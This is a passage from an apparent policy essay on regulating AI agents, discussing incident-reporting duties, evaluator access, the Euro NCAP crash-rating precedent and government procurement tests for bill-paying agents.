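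Laws can also begin with duties that don't depend on an accepted test. Companies can report a serious incident within 72 hours, as New York will require, even if nobody agrees on how to predict one. They can also give evaluators access, as Australia proposes. These duties could supply the evidence that today's tests lack if companies use the same definitions and also count the tasks in which nothing went wrong.

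Car safety offers a precedent for public testing without a duty to pass. In 1997 Euro NCAP, a programme backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, began publishing crash ratings based on stricter standards than the law required. Within months, Volvo's S40 earned four stars for protecting its occupants, which carmakers had complained no car could ever do. Other makers followed because buyers could see the results. New York's programme could test and rate agents already on sale in a similar way, since its researchers can obtain them as any customer would, but it would still need a test whose results buyers had reason to believe.

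A government could start with its own purchases, by requiring any agent that pays its bills to pass a test written for that job, with a fixed spending limit and an approved list of payees. Officials would already know how many bills each agent had handled and how much money had gone missing, so they could find out within a few years whether the test predicted losses. Most 2026 plans instead begin with frontier models that can do almost anything, and it is hardest to write an accepted test for those models.
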